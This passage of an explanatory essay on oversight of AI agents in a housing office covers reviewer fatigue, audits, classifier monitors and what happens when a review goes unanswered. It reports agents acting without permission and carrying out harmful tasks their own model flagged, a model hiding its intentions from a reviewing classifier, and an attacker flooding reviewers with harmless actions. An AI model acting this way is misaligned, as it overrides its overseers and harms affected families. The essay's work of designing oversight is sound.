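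The formula also leaves out fairness. An average error rate of one in 1,000 could hide a rate of one in 100 for 5% of applicants, perhaps because the software misreads their names. An office that looked only at the average would leave that group without review. Measuring harm in dollars creates a similar problem, because a $500 mistake may cause a poor family to lose its home but hardly affect a rich one.

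Some decisions may need a person's involvement to be legitimate, even if that person nearly always agrees with the software. Many people would think it wrong for a city to evict a family without any official taking responsibility. Legitimacy is also a reason to leave the housing office's fraud-check rule to a public body, whatever the expected savings.

The office also may not know *p*. A new model's error rate might be one in 500 or one in 5,000, and an official who wants fast decisions will be tempted to assume the lower rate. It is safer to calculate the break-even rate and ask whether the evidence shows that the true rate is below it. If the break-even rate is one in 700, the office would need to check about 2,100 decisions and find no harmful mistakes to be reasonably confident that the true rate is lower. Until then, it should keep reviewing the decisions.

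Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as risky. Turan had an AI model play different reviewers and judge the 125 actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe and the "cautious" one only 45. People might agree more than these simulated reviewers did, but an office should have several staff judge the same cases before it trusts any estimate of *p*.

### How carefully do people review?

The best recent evidence comes from coding agents, which often ask people for permission. Users approve 97 percent of requests in Claude Code, but that rate alone shows little about how well they review, because most requests are probably harmless. Anthropic's experiment is more informative because every tester saw a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked only 6 that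 it allowed.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. When users approved actions by hand, 6.3 percent of these sessions contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. These figures favor Anthropic's own product, and an AI model graded the harm. Users who approve actions by hand may also do riskier work. Still, the experiment found a gap in the same direction.

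People who are careful about one thing may be careless about another. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully checked most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users approve more requests and also hear about more problems. Even so, the result gives little reason to think warnings alone will make reviewers careful.

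There is also some evidence that scrutiny declines with experience. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code for public software projects. The reviewers approved 27.9 percent of submissions in their earliest reviews and 42.4 percent in their latest, while their comments per review fell by 22 percent. Their approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so they had not become more lenient in general. But the AI-written code may have improved, in which case checking it less closely would be reasonable.

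Fewer requests don't necessarily lead to more careful answers, though. In Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant that proposed 18 actions, 7 of which, such as reading private messages, went beyond its task. People who had to approve every action blocked 60 percent of those seven. People who first wrote standing rules saw only 11 requests on average but blocked 40 percent. This doesn't refute the fatigue explanation, because 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone and Yan added some of the rule-writers after random assignment had ended. But it suggests that an operator can't fix poor review just by cutting the number of requests.

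Another problem is *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes reviewers who stop forming their own understanding of the task and so fail to notice when the system is wrong. Over time, they may lose the skills to check it. A housing office could counter this by having a caseworker decide a sample of cases before she sees the agent's recommendations. This takes longer, but it would show whether she and the agent agree when she works independently.

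Reviewers also need to understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. A caseworker should see that a decision would stop a family's $1,000 monthly payment, not the database command that would stop it.

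She should also be able to change a proposed action, not just approve or refuse it. According to the Singapore Consensus, Amazon's Bedrock Agents offers a simple confirmation for straightforward actions and a second option that lets a person change the details or add information. In the housing office, the second option would let a caseworker replace a suspension with a letter.

An office should be cautious about using past approvals to justify less review. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. The same problem affects exclusions based on a long run of findings of no significant impact. A run of 3,000 approved corrections could mean that the corrections are harmless or that the clerks have stopped reading them.

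The office could tell the difference by adding some cases with known mistakes to the queue and blocking those actions whatever the reviewer decides. If staff catch 120 of 200 planted mistakes, the office has a rough estimate of 0.6 for *q*. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else check long runs of approvals. A new reviewer knows less about the work, but rotation may be worthwhile where the same person has approved nearly everything for months.

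Neither developer has removed people from review entirely. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves, and requests for OpenAI's agent to control an app go directly to the user.

### Who would notice a missed review?

Outsiders can challenge an agency's choice of review level under NEPA because a project is usually visible. A neighbor may see surveyors in a field or read a notice about a pipeline. But a job applicant whom a program has ranked 380th out of 400 knows only that nobody called, and would have trouble challenging how a ranking they can't see was sorted for review.

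An agency that sorts its own actions at least knows what it has permission to do, but an AI system may misjudge its permissions. OpenAI canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a September 2026 Reuters story carried by CNA.

An agent may also carry out a harmful task even when the same model can recognize the harm. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen, using five model settings. Depending on the setting, the agents carried out 16 to 68 percent of the harmful tasks that the same model, asked separately, had said to stop. This is another reason not to let the agent that proposed a decision do the quick check on it.

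Someone must then check whether the sorting is right. The main options are appeals, audits and a second AI model.

| | Appeals by affected people | Random audits | Independent classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions checked | Those that somebody disputes | A sample of those that skipped review | Potentially all of them |
| When | After the decision | Usually after the decision | Before the decision takes effect |
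| Main strength | Can reveal harm that nobody expected | Estimates how many mistakes the screen misses | Can prevent harm |
| Main weakness | People must know about the decision | Likely to miss rare disasters | May make the same mistakes as the agent |

Appeals are the closest equivalent to a NEPA lawsuit. They work best when the harm is obvious, as when a family's payment stops. When the harm is less obvious, the office would have to tell people that software was involved, what it decided and how to object. Even then, appeals would undercount mistakes. If 200 families wrongly lost money and one in ten appealed, the office would hear of only 20. It would hear of almost no mistakes in applicants' favor, because few people appeal an overpayment.

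Random audits do not depend on anyone complaining. Suppose 950,000 decisions a day skip review and auditors check 300 of them at random, spending 15 minutes on each, which would take about ten people. If they found no mistakes in one day, the error rate would probably be below 1 percent, which could still mean up to 9,500 mistakes a day. After 100 such days, they would have checked 30,000 decisions and could be fairly confident that the rate was below one in 10,000, or 95 mistakes a day.

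The auditors have to start counting mistakes again whenever the developer replaces the model. They may miss some mistakes, and if they catch only half, the true error rate is about twice what they find. It makes sense to check a larger share of the decisions that could do serious harm, since a random sample would consist mostly of trivial ones. The auditors would then have to adjust for the uneven sampling when they estimated the overall error rate.

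A classifier can check decisions before they take effect, but it has to balance missed dangers against false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier with a quick first stage that flags anything suspicious and a slower second stage that reconsiders what the first one flagged. The table applies the classifier's measured error rates to a million decisions, assuming that 1,000 are harmful and that a person spends 15 minutes on each flagged decision.

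| | Harmful decisions missed | Harmless decisions flagged | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 66 | About 85,000 | About 2,700 |
| Both stages | 170 | About 4,000 | About 150 |

Using only the cautious first stage would catch 104 more harmful decisions but require about 81,000 more reviews. With the costs in the earlier example, each extra review would cost $70 and prevent about $64 of harm on average, so it would not quite be worthwhile. Even with both stages, about five in six flagged decisions would be harmless, so reviewers could easily get used to approving them.

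These error rates are rough. The 17 percent miss rate after both stages comes from only 52 real actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent. The rates were also measured on coding work, so the housing office would have to measure its own.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some work has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. A caseworker's note to "tidy this file" could cause the same error in the housing office.

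To make the classifier harder to persuade, Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from it. Hiding them from human reviewers is also a good idea, at least at first. But a classifier can still miss deliberate deception. Trębacz and colleagues warn that OpenAI's reviewing agent does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions, because the model could make a harmful request look harmless.

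An office would probably need all three checks. The classifier could stop dangerous decisions, audits could measure what it missed, and appeals could reveal harms that neither the classifier nor the audits were designed to detect. The manager who wants faster decisions should not control the audits. A city auditor could choose the sample, see the full records and publish the results. Without an outside body like this, the office would be judging its own sorting, and would be even less likely to face a challenge than a federal agency is under NEPA.

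### Reviewing a rule once

An office can save a great deal of work by reviewing the rule for a class of decisions instead of each decision, much as an agency studies a whole program under NEPA. Suppose a committee spends 200 hours deciding when the agent may ask families to confirm their addresses, and the agent then sends 10,000 letters under that rule. Checking each letter for 15 minutes would take 2,500 hours.

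People may also pay more attention to a plan than to each step, as the rejection rates in Claude Code suggest. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that ask people to approve only the plan. It also cites Anthropic's figure that letting an agent act freely inside a sandbox cut approval requests by 84 percent. A sandbox helps only if someone has set its boundaries correctly.

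OpenAI uses rules of this kind for its own coding agents. As its *Running Codex safely* explains, the company lets the agents connect to expected internet addresses, blocks addresses it doesn't want them to reach, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Staff decide once which addresses to allow or block, instead of every time an agent tries to connect.

Yan's experiment shows how such rules can fail. For each of four kinds of action, such as spending money, participants chose whether the assistant could act freely, had to ask first or could never act. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left nearly all the hard decisions for later. They then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions the assistant asked about. The participants had only a few minutes and very broad categories, so a committee with data on past cases could do better. But a committee that also chose "ask a person"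 for every difficult class of decision would settle very little.

A rule also needs software that can recognize which decisions it covers. Yan tested a classifier that sorted tools, the functions an agent can use, by their likely consequences. When Yan simulated a ban on each kind of action, the classifier let through 14 percent of the tools it should have blocked. Asking a person about uncertain cases reduced this to 11 percent but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4 to 7 percent. The classifier had made the remaining mistakes with confidence.

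As with tiering under NEPA, the committee should record which questions it leaves to individual cases, such as whether someone in the family is hiding from an abuser. It should also set a date to review the results, much sooner than NEPA's five-year limit, because the model may change within months.

### When the reviewer does not answer

A missed deadline does not approve a pipeline under NEPA, but an AI operator could choose a different default.

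The earlier formula can help decide how long a decision should wait for review. Suppose a review would prevent $100 of harm and costs $50 in staff time, while each day of delay costs $20. The review is worthwhile if the office expects to finish it within two and a half days. If the wait is longer, the staff time and delay together will cost more than the harm prevented, which is a reason to hire reviewers or escalate fewer decisions of that kind. If the office let overdue decisions go ahead, a manager could avoid review by understaffing the review team.

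The right default depends mainly on which mistake would be harder to repair.

| If nobody answers in time | Suitable for | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The decision goes ahead | Minor changes that the office can easily undo | Busy periods get the least review |
| The system refuses the decision | Actions that could do severe or permanent harm | People who need help may not get it |
| A temporary measure takes effect | Urgent cases where both acting and waiting could do harm | The temporary measure may last too long |

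Developers of coding agents tend to treat silence as refusal. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the system escalates to a person. If it is running in a mode where nobody can respond, it ends the session. Stopping does little harm when the agent is editing software, because the user can restart it in the morning. The same rule would be bad for emergency rent payments, which can't wait.

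If the office makes a small interim payment instead, it should also pass the case to a second reviewer with a deadline, and publish how often both reviewers miss their deadlines. Otherwise, the small payment could become the office's normal response to an emergency.

The default also affects what happens if an attacker floods the queue. In Turan's simulation, an attacker hid one malicious action behind 50 harmless ones. When the software escalated 88 percent of routine actions, the tired reviewer approved the malicious one 40 percent of the time. When the software escalated only 26 percent, the reviewer still caught it, though the attacker could succeed by adding many more harmless actions.

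If unanswered requests were approved by default, the attacker could succeed just by sending more than the reviewer could handle in time. Refusing them by default would let the same flood block legitimate payments for everyone in the queue. The office could limit both dangers by capping how many requests one agent or account may send, and by keeping a separate queue for urgent cases. The cap would sometimes delay an honest applicant with an unusually complicated claim, so a person should be able to lift it.
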